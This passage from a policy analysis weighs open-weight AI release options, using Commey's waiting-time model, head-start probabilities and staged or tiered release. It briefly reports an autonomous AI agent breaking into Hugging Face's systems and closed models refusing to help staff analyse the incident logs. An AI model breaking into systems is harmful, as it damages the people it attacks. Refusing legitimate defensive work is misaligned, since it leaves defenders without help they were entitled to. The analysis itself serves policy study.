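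In the full model, giving defenders a head start did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards at the baseline values. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start in 31.3 per cent, control in 18.3 per cent and release with almost no safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities, because he chose the ranges of values himself. When he widened the ranges, control was best almost as often (32.3 per cent) as immediate release with safeguards (33.4 per cent).

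The delay-based argument for release assumes that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, but nobody has measured either rate. The ranking also depends heavily on how much benefit Commey assigns to openness, which he calls his most consequential structural assumption.

The model also assumes that attackers' and defenders' waiting times are independent, which fits theft or distillation better than publication by a rival. When Moonshot published K3, both groups could download it on the same day. If K3 is good enough for both, withholding a similar American model delays neither very much. American restrictions on Chinese models could change this, because agencies and contractors would obey them but criminals would not. In that case, the waiting-time model gives some support to publishing an American alternative with safeguards.

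### The defence of saying nothing

Officials can reasonably leave a capability limit out of an action plan, because thresholds go out of date quickly. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with just under 10^25 operations before fine-tuning, and it is much more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind when they chose that threshold. A plan that lasts for years could easily set a limit that restricts harmless models but misses dangerous ones trained more efficiently.

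Thresholds go out of date, which is a good reason to keep numbers out of a plan, but a plan could still give an agency the job of choosing tests and reviewing them every six months. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA already has to decide how good at hacking a closed model must be to qualify for testing, so the government accepts that officials can set and revise such a level.

Another defence is that limits in one country push users towards foreign models. Raschka's figures partly support this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days closer to the frontier than Amazon's Ergo. If the US government had blocked Ergo, people would still have had a stronger Chinese model. The argument is much weaker for a model that would be the first to make a dangerous capability public, because users would have no equivalent foreign model to switch to. Even a four-month delay would then give defenders useful time.

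Restriction can also leave defenders without help. Commey describes how Hugging Face investigated the autonomous agent that had broken into its systems in July 2026. When its staff tried to use commercial closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model with weak safeguards, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused.

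The third defence is that marginal risk may be small, as it appears to have been for gpt-oss. This may well be true of most releases, but OpenAI knew it was true of gpt-oss only after testing. A government that relies on this defence needs someone to check for exceptions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is riskier for open-weight models than for closed ones because a developer cannot withdraw an open release once the evidence arrives.

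On balance, the defence justifies leaving most open models alone, but not failing to specify who examines the few that would be more capable in hacking or biology than any model already available to download. Testing those would affect a handful of releases a year and would not require permanently banning any of them.

### Staged and tiered release

Several proposals would give governments and companies options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a developer would open a model more widely only when it had credible evidence that the risks could be managed, and would otherwise restrict access or withhold the weights. Small and well-understood models could still circulate freely. However, someone would have to judge the evidence, and a cautious judge could keep useful models closed for years because safety is hard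 to prove.

Developers can instead release a model in stages, publishing the full weights last. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later, after releasing smaller ones. Moonshot opened K3 as an online service 11 days before it published the weights. This lets developers watch for misuse and correct faults while they still control the model. However, smaller companies and researchers have to wait, and developers learn little from an online service about what people will do once they can change the weights.

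A head start for defenders is a form of staged release in which selected organisations get the model before everyone else. It protects people only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. For a window of length τ, Commey gives the chance of this as

P = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

where μ is the rate at which the selected defenders put protection in place. His baseline of 2.5 a year means that they take 4.8 months on average. The table applies that rate, and a λ_S of 0.95, to several possible windows.

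| Length of head start | Chance that a selected defender is ready in time |
|---|---|
| 11 days, the time between K3's launch and its weights | 7% |
| 30 days, the longest early government access under the June 2026 order | 18% |
| 4 months, the shortest lag AISI measured in 2026 | 50% |
| 7 months, the longest lag AISI measured in 2026 | 63% |
| No limit | 72% |

The values are illustrative, but they show why a window of a few weeks does little unless defenders are very fast. Even an unlimited window fails more than a quarter of the time, because some adversaries find a substitute first. In Commey's example with slower defenders and faster adversaries, a one-year window succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

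Commey therefore proposes tying the end of the window to results, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not otherwise protect themselves. Few of these results are on record. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and ranks software flaws found with AI, but it published no figures on how quickly anyone fixed them. Without such figures, officials cannot tell whether a head start protected the public or only gave some companies earlier access.

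Choosing the recipients is a problem too. A short list leaves out many of the maintainers who would have to fix the software, but a long one makes a leak more likely. The developer may also prefer a long window because it can sell access while nobody else has the weights. An independent body could set the conditions for ending the window, but it would need the right to see the model early and staff who can test it.

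Publishing with safeguards that experts can remove is the least burdensome middle course. In Commey's model it often does better than control, because the safeguards still deter casual misuse. Legitimate users lose out when the released model refuses their requests, as Hugging Face found with closed models. For such cases, Commey suggests that hospitals, utilities and incident responders keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that providers offer identified responders an emergency mode with strict logging. Either arrangement would have to be ready before an attack, and a small utility may lack the money or staff to maintain it.
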